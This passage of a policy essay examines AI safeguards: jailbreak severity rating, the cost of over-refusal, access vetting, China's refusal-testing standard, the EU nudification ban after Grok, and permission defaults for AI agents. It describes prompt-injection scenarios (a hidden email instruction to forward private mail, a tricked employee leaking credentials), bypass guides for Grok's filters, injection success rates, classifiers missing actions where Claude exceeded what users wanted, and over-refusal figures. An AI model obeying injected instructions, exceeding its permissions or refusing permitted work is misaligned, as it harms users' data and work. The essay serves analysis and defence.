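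Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used software. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had gotten a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else could. Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

If Anthropic's tests of other models are right, Amazon's bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 too. But a company shouldn't be the only judge of an incident on a scale it wrote, especially just after that incident took its best product off the market. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a better arrangement four days before the controls ended. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommended that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and rate it themselves. The government's response would range from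 asking for a patch to cutting off public access, depending on the rating.

CNAS's four criteria mostly overlap with Anthropic's. The first three are how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or also during long tasks that an AI agent carries out by itself. Depth would be a useful addition to Anthropic's scale because an agent that can carry out a whole attack is much more dangerous than a chatbot that answers one question about it.

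Anthropic is developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, but no agreed industry version seems to have appeared yet. Anthropic has also opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks in Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* calls the channel unusually transparent, because anyone can use it without signing a confidentiality agreement and can report the same jailbreak to other companies. But Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports, and the channel covers only cybersecurity.

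### What caution costs harmless users

Imagine that people start one million sessions with Fable and that 5% of them involve a fallback, the upper limit of what Anthropic reported. Imagine also that 100 of the million sessions are malicious, a number invented for this example, and that the classifiers catch every one of them:

- sessions with a fallback: 1,000,000 × 5% = 50,000
- harmless sessions among them: 50,000 − 100 = 49,900, or 99.8%

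For each malicious session that the classifiers catch, 499 harmless ones get a weaker answer. Malicious sessions are so rare in this example that even a much more precise filter would mostly affect harmless people. If there were 60% fewer fallbacks and the classifiers still caught all 100 malicious sessions, 19,900 of the 20,000 affected sessions (99.5%) would be harmless.

This may still be a good trade. If a weaker answer costs each harmless user $1 on average (also an invented figure), the total cost is $49,900, and the filter is worth having if it prevents more than $499 of harm per malicious session. Preventing a single $1 million cyberattack would cover the cost 20 times over. But the benefit only includes harm that the attacker couldn't have caused with Opus 4.8 or another company's model, so the filter may be worth much less if similar models are easy to get.

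Fallbacks are also spread unevenly across users, which the average doesn't show. An accountant might use Fable for months without one, while at launch a biologist would have had one for almost every work question. The harmless users most affected are often those with the best reasons to use a powerful model.

### How Anthropic relaxed the filters

Over the following months, Anthropic narrowed the filters and found other ways to give people access to the blocked capabilities. On 7 August it introduced a new biology classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable could now answer most questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

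Later that month Anthropic found a way to offer Mythos 5 without letting people prompt it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a product that scans a company's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested fixes. Customers can't ask the model to write an attack. Because the product limits the model's output instead of who may use it, Anthropic doesn't have to judge every customer's motives. But this works only for jobs that Anthropic or a partner has built a product for, so a researcher with an unusual problem still needs direct access.

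The biggest change for security work came with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, people could now use the public model to find software vulnerabilities. Less than three months earlier, the government had forced Fable offline over a bypass that allowed much the same use. The model still passes requests to write exploits or carry out penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) to a weaker model. Anthropic expected its cybersecurity filters to intervene about 60% less often per session in its coding tool. It also said it had found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak, a much easier standard to meet than having no jailbreaks at all.

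Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November with the same division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says organisations can apply for Mythos through two recently expanded verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences. The public version keeps strong safeguards in both fields.

Anthropic was probably right to start with strict filters and relax them step by step, since customers notice an overly strict filter sooner than an overly loose one, as with Azure and Gemini. However, Anthropic made all these changes itself, and outsiders can't easily check whether the new classifiers let more harmful requests through.

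### Approval at OpenAI

OpenAI began vetting people for cybersecurity work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities doesn't show whether the person wants to fix them or use them to break in, so the company also considers who is asking.

Its current programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and individuals can apply. Daybreak Red covers advanced security testing and is open only to approved organisations. OpenAI sets out what each tier unlocks:

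| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with a separate approval |

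After an organization is approved, its employees keep the standard safeguards until an administrator gives selected employees or projects access. In Codex, OpenAI's coding app, those employees also have to turn on Daybreak, which is off by default. At an approved bank, the marketing staff would keep the standard safeguards, and so would a security analyst who forgot the second step. The analyst would soon notice an unnecessary refusal and could then turn Daybreak on.

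This combines an approval-only setting with an adjustable one. OpenAI decides which customers may have fewer refusals, and those customers decide when to turn the setting on. The second step gives some protection against careless employees and vetting mistakes, though an approved customer with bad intentions would just turn the setting on.

OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone doesn't guarantee access. That is fairer than Microsoft's practice of basing approval largely on whether the applicant has an account manager. But approved customers can't use Daybreak in products for their own clients, so a small company that sells security tools has to go through a separate partner programme. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish how many applicants it rejects or why, so it is hard to tell whether legitimate researchers are getting access.

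### Why GitHub left Fable off

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, lets customers choose among models from several companies. When GitHub added Fable 5 on 9 June, Pro+ and Max subscribers could pick it from a menu. For Business and Enterprise plans, GitHub (2026) left Fable 5 off until an administrator turned it on, and warned that the model required data retention.

In August GitHub let administrators set one default for most new models, so that they wouldn't have to approve each one. The default does not apply to open-weight models or models that require data retention, which stay off whatever the default is (GitHub, *Global model policy generally available*, 2026). GitHub's *About default availability of Copilot models* lists Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 among the exceptions, as models that GitHub's data retention agreement doesn't cover. When GitHub added Fable 5.1 in September, it was also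 off by default for business customers (GitHub, 2026).

The 30-day retention rule helps Anthropic catch misuse, but for a business that uses Copilot, it means another company keeps copies of its private code for a month. GitHub's default leaves the decision to accept this to an administrator, who is more likely than an individual programmer to know what the business has promised its clients about their data.

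To avoid this conflict, Anthropic has been developing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers would store the data in cloud storage they control, and by default their own staff would do any human review. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention. For those customers, it temporarily gave up retention, a safeguard it had described in June as part of its defence against jailbreaks.

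## Output filters required by law in China and the European Union

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic mostly decide for themselves how much their filters block. In China, a company that offers a chatbot to the public must show that the chatbot refuses certain questions and answers others. Since 2 December 2026, EU law has required providers of AI image tools to prevent those tools from making sexual images of real people without their consent.

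### China's registration system

China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before a company offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. That covers most public chatbots. In March 2024 a government standards committee published TC260-003, a technical document that gave companies a clear standard for the assessment, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard built on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the firms that must pass the assessment helped draft the national standard, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

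The "T" in the name means that the standard is only recommended. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions explains that such standards become obligations in practice when the regulator relies on them. The text itself, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), describes three tests of what a model says:

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
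|---|---|---|---|
| Are its answers acceptable? | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% contain none of the listed risks |
| Does it refuse what it should? | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Does it answer what it should? | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The first question bank covers 31 kinds of risk, from incitement to subvert the state to breaches of privacy. The second covers the 17 that involve violations of "socialist core values" or discrimination. The third must include harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as China's political system, ethnic groups, history and national heroes. Testers should update all three at least monthly.

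The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, but the two refusal limits appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires a service to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

The limit on wrongful refusals is unusual. Azure and Gemini customers can complain about an overly strict filter, but no rule limits how many harmless requests Microsoft or Google may block. Jev, the filter that Cognetti and Krishnamachari tested, would have met the first refusal limit on their prompts but failed the second, because 10.8% of safe prompts went unanswered. Those safe prompts were designed to look harmful, though, so the comparison is slightly unfair to Jev.

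### A chatbot that just passes

If a company tested a new chatbot on 300 questions from each refusal bank, the chatbot would pass both tests if it refused 288 (96%) of the questions it should refuse and 12 (4%) of those it should answer.

But 300 questions are only a sample of everything that people might ask. The usual 95% margin of error on the first result is:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 300) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

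The chatbot's true refusal rate on questions like these could therefore plausibly be from about 94% to 98%. The second result has the same margin of error, so the true rate of wrongful refusals could be above 6%. The company has passed the test without showing that its chatbot meets either limit.

A worse chatbot, with a true refusal rate of 93%, would also have about a 10% chance of passing the first refusal test by luck. If the company could try five times with a fresh sample each time, its chance of passing at least once would be about 42%. A sample of 3,000 would cut the margin of error to 0.7 points, and an outside tester who allowed only one attempt would stop the company from benefiting by repeating the test.

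A larger problem is that the pass mark applies to all the questions together. A bank of 500 needs only 20 questions on the promotion of terrorism, and about 12 of those would turn up in a sample of 300. A chatbot that answered all 12 and refused everything else would score 96%. It might well pass the test of acceptable answers too, because the bank for that test needs only 50 questions on terrorism out of 2,000, and failing all of them would use up 2.5 of the 10 percentage points that the standard allows for failures. A separate pass mark for each of the most serious risks would fix this, but the banks would have to be much bigger, since 12 questions are too few to measure a refusal rate precisely.

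### What Chinese models suppress

*Translation snapshot Chinese generative AI safety standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised around the world. Other items, such as guidelines on how to answer questions about China's political system and history, are specific to the country's tightly censored internet. The 2025 standard lists both promoting terrorism and "harming the national image" as risks.

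Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, who study Chinese politics, asked models from China and elsewhere the same political questions. The Chinese models refused more often, and their answers tended to be shorter and less accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the standard, because Chinese companies were also subject to older censorship rules and train their models on text that censors have already filtered.

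DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, was censored through its training and evidently also by a separate output filter in the company's app. The app refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and on some other subjects users watched it write an answer and then delete it. People who downloaded the weights and ran them elsewhere avoided the filter, but the model still often refused or repeated the Chinese government's position because of its training. Other developers could then remove this behavior with further training.

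The limit on wrongful refusals may encourage the second habit. In a bank of 500 questions with the minimum of 20 on each sensitive subject, a chatbot could refuse every question about Chinese history and still pass, with a refusal rate of 4%. If it also refused every question about the political system, the rate would reach 8% and it would fail. Its developer therefore has to train it to answer questions on most of these subjects without including any of the listed risks, and the easiest way to do that is to have it repeat the official account. It is harder for readers to notice that a fluent answer leaves out the massacre than to notice a refusal.

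The standard applies to services that companies offer to the public, so it doesn't cover someone who runs a model on their own computer for their own use. It does cover models that companies install on phones. These models need a built-in module that checks answers against a keyword list and updates the list whenever the phone is online.

Most of the testing method would work just as well with other content. A regulator could keep the question banks, the two opposite limits and the monthly updates, and replace the political questions with requests for weapons instructions. Other requirements call for more caution. Testers should maintain a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it weekly, but such a list can suppress news as quickly as it blocks a new scam. Services must also suspend users who repeatedly enter forbidden content. A country that borrowed the method would need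 to define its forbidden categories narrowly in a published law and let people challenge them in court.

It is uncertain how strictly China applies these requirements. According to an introductory note to the English translation, officials may be unable to enforce the more stringent parts because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models often.

### Grok's image editing

The European rule began with a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that works inside the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could ask Grok to undress people in ordinary photos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* reports that the victims included women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors.

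Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this number from a sample of Grok's images, so it is an estimate rather than a minimum. Even if it were several times too high, thousands of such images would have appeared on one of the world's largest social networks.

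X initially blamed users, and its safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The warning may deter some people, but it doesn't change the tool, just as a router maker's warning to intruders would leave a shared default password in place. Jaruszewski (2026) reported in *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* that Grok was still producing sexualised images of prominent women and minors on 7 January.

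Within about a week, xAI made two changes. It limited Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could make the images but did not restrict what subscribers could request. It then said it had blocked Grok on X, including for subscribers, from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis.

The second change was a real safeguard, but it didn't solve the problem. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June WIRED found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's website. Users might have made some of them before January, so they are stronger evidence of poor moderation than of a failed filter. But Clubic also reports that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating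 publicly.

Vergnolle thinks the safeguards were weak because the company had devoted few resources to them. Internal documents reportedly show that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. X had published three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. None of the reports listed Grok as a risk, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

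Regulators moved more slowly than xAI. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation of X in January and could fine it £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom published an update on the case on 14 October (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act and had not announced a decision by early December.

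### What the EU now prohibits

The European Union amended its AI Act within the year to ban "nudification" tools. The Commission's original package of amendments, proposed in November 2025, did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, while the European Parliament pushed for something similar, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. In the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement, co-rapporteur Michael McNamara called the result "an outright ban on AI nudification apps".

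For general image tools, that overstates it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) treats a provider in one of two ways. If a system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material, the provider can't offer it at all. Otherwise, the ban applies only if two things are true:

- The system makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without anyone having to modify it significantly.
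- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons, so someone who makes fake nudes of a former partner at home would normally fall under criminal law instead.

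The prohibited material is a realistic depiction of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Child sexual abuse material is prohibited separately, including when it is entirely synthetic. Applied to some examples, the rule works roughly like this:

| Example | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| A website that offers to undress anyone in a photo | Yes |
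| A general image editor that does so on request and has no effective filter | Yes |
| The same editor with up-to-date filters that someone occasionally gets past | Probably not, if the provider fixes the bypasses it learns of |
| A design studio that uses the unfiltered editor for product photos | Not to the studio, though the editor's provider is in breach |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No |
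| A realistic sexual image of an invented child | Yes |
| A medical image made with the patient's explicit consent | No |
| A real adult edited into swimwear that exposes no intimate parts | No |

The last row is surprising, because edits that put women in bikinis were a large part of the complaints in January. The law counts exposed buttocks as intimate parts, so it would cover some of those images, but many would fall outside it. xAI's announced restriction goes further than the law on this point.

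The regulation's preamble lists safeguards providers could use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts and outputs with classifiers, detecting abuse, and letting people report images. Providers don't have to use every one. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. What a provider must do after a bypass depends partly on how it released the system, which matters for open-weight models.

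This comes closer than any other law discussed so far to requiring a misuse filter by default. A provider could hardly comply by offering deployers a filter that is off by default, as Google does with Gemini's adjustable filters, unless refusal training or locked filters already prevented the misuse.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €700 million, compared with €250 million under the Cyber Resilience Act. Euronews (2026) reports that national authorities can take unsafe AI products off the market and that the rule also covers foreign developers who serve people in Europe.

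The Commission itself enforces the ban for AI systems embedded in very large platforms, such as Grok in X. It is supposed to start from the platform's risk reports under the Digital Services Act, but X's reports would be a poor starting point if Vergnolle is right about them.

The ban had little visible effect on its first day. Nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online that afternoon, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament described in NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites drew more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to be offline was subject to Estonian law. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of such tools. One day is too short to judge a law, but fines will be hard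 to enforce against sites run from outside Europe, so app stores, advertisers and payment companies may matter more.

### A test before launch or a ban on an outcome

China gives companies a numerical target to meet before launch, whereas the EU requires them to prevent an outcome, and they may only learn that their safeguards were inadequate when a regulator opens a case. Guidelines would help, but Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a draft until 8 January 2027, more than a month after the ban began to apply.

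A single number can be far too lenient, though. If people send an image tool a million requests to undress someone and it refuses 95%, it still makes 50,000 images. China's pass mark would allow that, while the EU's requirement to prevent the outcome "reliably" probably would not. A stricter mark needs a bigger test. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one request in 1,000 succeeds, a tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a single failure:

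3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of prompt tested. Users invent new ones, as the guides to getting around Grok's restrictions show. The EU rule handles this better because it requires providers to correct misuse that comes to light. The difference is one of emphasis, since the Chinese standard also requires monitoring after launch and a new in-house assessment after important updates.

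The EU rule has the opposite weakness. It sets no limit on wrongful refusals, so a provider could comply by refusing to edit any photo of a person. The Commission could borrow from China and describe in its guidelines a test with two banks, one of prohibited requests and one of lawful requests that look similar, such as swimwear adverts and medical diagrams. Passing shouldn't guarantee compliance, since a company could train its model on the test, but if both error rates were published, regulators could see which providers were careless and which were blocking too much.

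Such tests would be hard to run for child abuse material, because making it is a crime even for a tester. The regulation exempts legitimate testing where national law provides a defence, so whether an outside tester can check this safeguard will depend on the country.

### Free expression and blocking too much

EU legislators acknowledge that the ban interferes with free expression and the freedom to run a business. They call it justified because it protects other people's rights and is narrow, covering only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German digital rights group, warned about side effects for open-source AI and asked for a ban that generally excluded depictions of fictional people and applied only to systems without adequate safeguards. The final text largely follows both requests, but it still covers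 sexual images of fictional children and systems made for the prohibited purpose, whatever their safeguards.

Providers may still block more than the law requires. A company that faces a fine of 7% of its turnover for letting too much through, and no penalty for refusing too much, will probably refuse a lot of lawful nudity. The exemptions allow providers to offer medical or artistic images but don't require them to. Overblocking seems tolerable for this kind of content, since few people have a good reason to make realistic nudes of someone who hasn't agreed to them, and artists have other tools.

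The same reasoning would not justify China's list, because people lose a great deal when they can't get an honest answer about their own government and almost nothing of value when they can't get an AI to undress a colleague in an image. The 5% limit on wrongful refusals doesn't solve this problem, since it measures whether the chatbot answers, not whether the answer is true. In the United States, a government list of forbidden political answers would almost certainly violate the First Amendment.

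Vergnolle raises a different objection, that Europe already had a law against what happened on X and should have enforced it. McNamara told Euronews that until now there had been "a big lack of legal certainty", since no single law specifically prohibited these tools. Vergnolle has the stronger argument about Grok, because X was already legally bound to assess and reduce the risks of its service. But the Digital Services Act imposes those duties only on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The nudification sites are much smaller, so the ban gives regulators a new power over them.

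## AI agents whose tools start switched off

China's standard and the EU's ban both concern what a model writes or draws. An AI agent can do harm with output that no content filter would flag, because its tools turn text into action. For example, a model with its tools switched off can only suggest an ordinary command to delete a folder, which has no effect until a person runs it. With its tools on, the model can run the command itself, so a mistake destroys files.

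Security engineers limit this risk by giving a program only the access it needs for its job, a practice called least privilege. The risk is greatest when someone tries prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

### "Tidy my inbox"

Suppose a user asks an assistant to "tidy my inbox", and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. The result depends on the assistant's default:

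| Default | What the user gets | What the hidden instruction could do |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | Advice on sorting the emails that the user pastes in | Distort the advice |
| Approval for each action | A tidy inbox, after many clicks | Produce a request to forward the messages, which the user might approve |
| Full access | A tidy inbox with no further effort | Forward the messages before the user notices |

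Without tools, the assistant is fairly safe but leaves most of the work to the user. Requiring the user to approve each action is a compromise, but it relies on them spotting one bad request among perhaps 200 good ones.

Least privilege works better for tidying an inbox, which requires permission to move messages but not to send or permanently delete them. With only that permission, the assistant could work without interruptions, and a hidden instruction could do little more than get emails filed in the wrong place. But the maker of a general assistant doesn't know whether the next user will want an inbox tidied or every email in it answered, and has to pick a default for both.

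### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, could originally read files by default but had to ask users before changing them or running most commands. Users approved about 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, and 97% in a later count.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a better test, with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands,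 or 89%.

The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier allowed, so using the classifier and human approval together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the results supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make. But they caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which suggests that the prompts wear people out. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are partly a matter of taste, but people also seem to pay more attention to an occasional question that they understand.

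### Why people turn the prompts off

By default, OpenAI's Codex can edit files and run commands within a chosen folder without asking, but it needs approval to go outside that folder or use the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these restrictions still frustrate people. Some switch to Full Access, which removes the folder and network limits along with the prompts. Others approve whole groups of commands in advance. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority had approved every command beginning with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer could write.

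Anthropic found similar habits among its users. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing approval for some commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

It's easy to see why. Each prompt costs a few seconds and some concentration, and the command is nearly always safe. But a user who turns off the prompts for all those safe commands also turns them off for the rare dangerous one. The formula for MFA, coverage times effectiveness, gives a rough idea of how much protection is left. If prompts appear in 75% of sessions and people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands:

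0.75 × 0.136 ≈ 10%

A classifier that catches 89% would protect people just as well even if only 11.5% of sessions used it. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different groups of people, but the gap is very large.

### Sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A sandbox confines an agent to certain folders and internet addresses and lets it work freely within those limits. Anthropic says a sandbox has to restrict both, because a hijacked agent with open network access could send out any file it can read, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and reach the network. After Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%.

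OpenAI combines a sandbox with a second AI agent that reviews any action the first tries to take outside it. In an illustration from Trębacz and colleagues, Codex takes 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would previously have interrupted a person. The reviewer approves 713 and rejects seven. Codex finds a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases, so it stops to ask a person only three times.

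On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its apps. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, which gave their administrators time to review the change.

Automatic reviewers also make mistakes. An early version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every command, and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

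How much a reviewer adds also depends on the model. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents with 720 prompt injection attempts per model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so auto mode had little to prevent. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Codex's reviewer, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

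A sandbox protects better than a classifier when an attacker has fooled the user. In an internal exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a prompt designed to make it send out login credentials, and the attack worked in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier had nothing suspicious to detect because the instruction came from the user, but a limit on files or network connections would have blocked the attack.

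Sandboxes have gaps too. The one built into Claude Code restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's file tools and connectors to other software still run directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *Sandbox environments*. If a sandbox allows any network access, an agent inside it can also leak any data the agent can read.

For Cowork, an agent for office workers, Anthropic decided that users shouldn't have to judge commands. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user selects. One setting lets Claude read and change the files in a folder but not delete them, which is close to the limited permission that would suit the inbox.

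### OpenClaw's changing defaults

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer and connects to email, calendars and other services. It became popular in the last week of January 2026, when the number of installations visible on the internet rose from about 1,000 to the 21,639 that Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted on 31 January.

The security company SecurityScorecard found 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations at 28,663 internet addresses and judged that 63% of those it observed were vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The blog longform.social reports two later counts, 135,000 from SecurityScorecard in February and 63,070 from Censys on 31 March, and says the companies used different methods. Most of the installations that Censys could reach still required an access token, so an exposed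 installation isn't necessarily open to intruders.

The two companies also disagree about the cause. Censys says OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on by default, which would mean that owners exposed it themselves. According to Techzine, SecurityScorecard says it accepted connections from anywhere by default, which would make the default responsible. OpenClaw's later documentation supports Censys, but earlier versions may have differed. OpenClaw has since removed the option to run its control system without authentication, much as lawmakers banned shared router passwords.

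OpenClaw has been less consistent about tools. In March 2026 it stopped giving new installations broad access to coding and system tools unless the owner asked for it. It later made file and command tools the default again, in a change it listed as a fix. In April it went further and let agents run commands on the owner's computer without approval, a setting it calls "YOLO mode".

OpenClaw's security guide defends this as "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about how the product should feel to use. The guide assumes that one trusted person runs the assistant on their own machine. Trusting the owner is reasonable, but it doesn't protect against prompt injection, where the instructions come from someone else. By default, strangers can't message the assistant until the owner approves them, but an attacker could still plant instructions on a web page that the assistant reads.

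The same guide tells owners to start with "the smallest access that still works" and offers a "hardened baseline" that blocks commands. CISA and its partners wanted makers to replace hardening guides like this one with safer defaults.

Upgrades can also loosen settings that an owner left at their defaults. According to the release notes for OpenClaw v2026.9.2, agents that share an installation can now read each other's conversations, including those with other users, if they have the relevant tools and the owner hasn't set limits. An owner who skips the notes could miss this, as with Google's change to its Gemini filters.

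### Switches for higher-risk features

In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations using ChatGPT, and in June it began extending the mode to personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode turns off features such as Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, and limits browsing to stored copies of web pages. This leaves fewer ways for hidden instructions to send a user's data to an attacker, even if the model follows them.

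Lockdown Mode starts switched off, so it isn't a secure default. OpenAI says most people don't need it, and many would dislike losing so much of the product. It could help an executive with confidential files, for example, but only if that person knows it exists. An administrator can impose it on staff and choose which apps they may still use.

OpenAI also attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to some features, including network access in Codex, which is off by default in the versions that run on a user's own computer. A settings screen explains what turning on access changes, what the risks are and when it is appropriate. This explanation resembles the "loosening guide" that CISA recommended.

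Microsoft made a similar choice in late 2025, when it added experimental agent features to test versions of Windows 11. The features are off by default, and only an administrator can turn them on. That setting applies to everyone who uses the computer, so a parent could enable the features for a child without realising it.

### Who controls an agent's tools

Responsibility for these settings falls on several parties:

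| Party | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | How easily hidden instructions fool the model | Anthropic trains Claude to resist them |
| Agent's maker | Which tools exist and how they start | OpenAI ships Codex with network access off |
| Employer | Which settings its staff may choose | A company can confine Codex to its sandbox |
| User | Settings within those limits, and which accounts to connect | A Claude Code user can switch modes with a keystroke |

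One company may both provide the model and make the agent, as Anthropic does with Claude and Claude Code. When someone else makes the agent, they can override the model provider's choices. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, if an owner runs Claude's command-line tool through OpenClaw with YOLO mode on, OpenClaw bypasses Claude's own permission prompts. A rule that applied only to Anthropic's defaults would not cover this.

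Employers can protect people who would otherwise turn safeguards off. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows how a company can stop its employees from choosing Full Access, and Claude Code's administrators can set a default mode or disable auto mode. Freelancers and hobbyists have no administrator, so the maker's default matters most for them.

### Official advice and possible rules

Britain's NCSC warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models don't reliably separate instructions from the data they read. It advised developers to limit what a system can do if an injection succeeds. Belgium's cybersecurity centre has warned about flaws in OpenClaw and the broad access it needs, according to Techzine. In January 2026, NIST's CAISI asked the public for evidence on how to secure agents, including how to restrict and monitor their access,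 but the request did not set a standard.

Tighter defaults have a cost. Anthropic reports that auto mode's users at business customers produce about 25% more proposed code changes, though keen programmers may simply be more likely to adopt it. There seems to be no public count of the harm that agents cause, so nobody can say exactly how much lost work a tool restriction is worth. But some restrictions cost little and are specific enough to write into a rule:

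- The agent's control page accepts connections only from the same computer, and never without a password or token.
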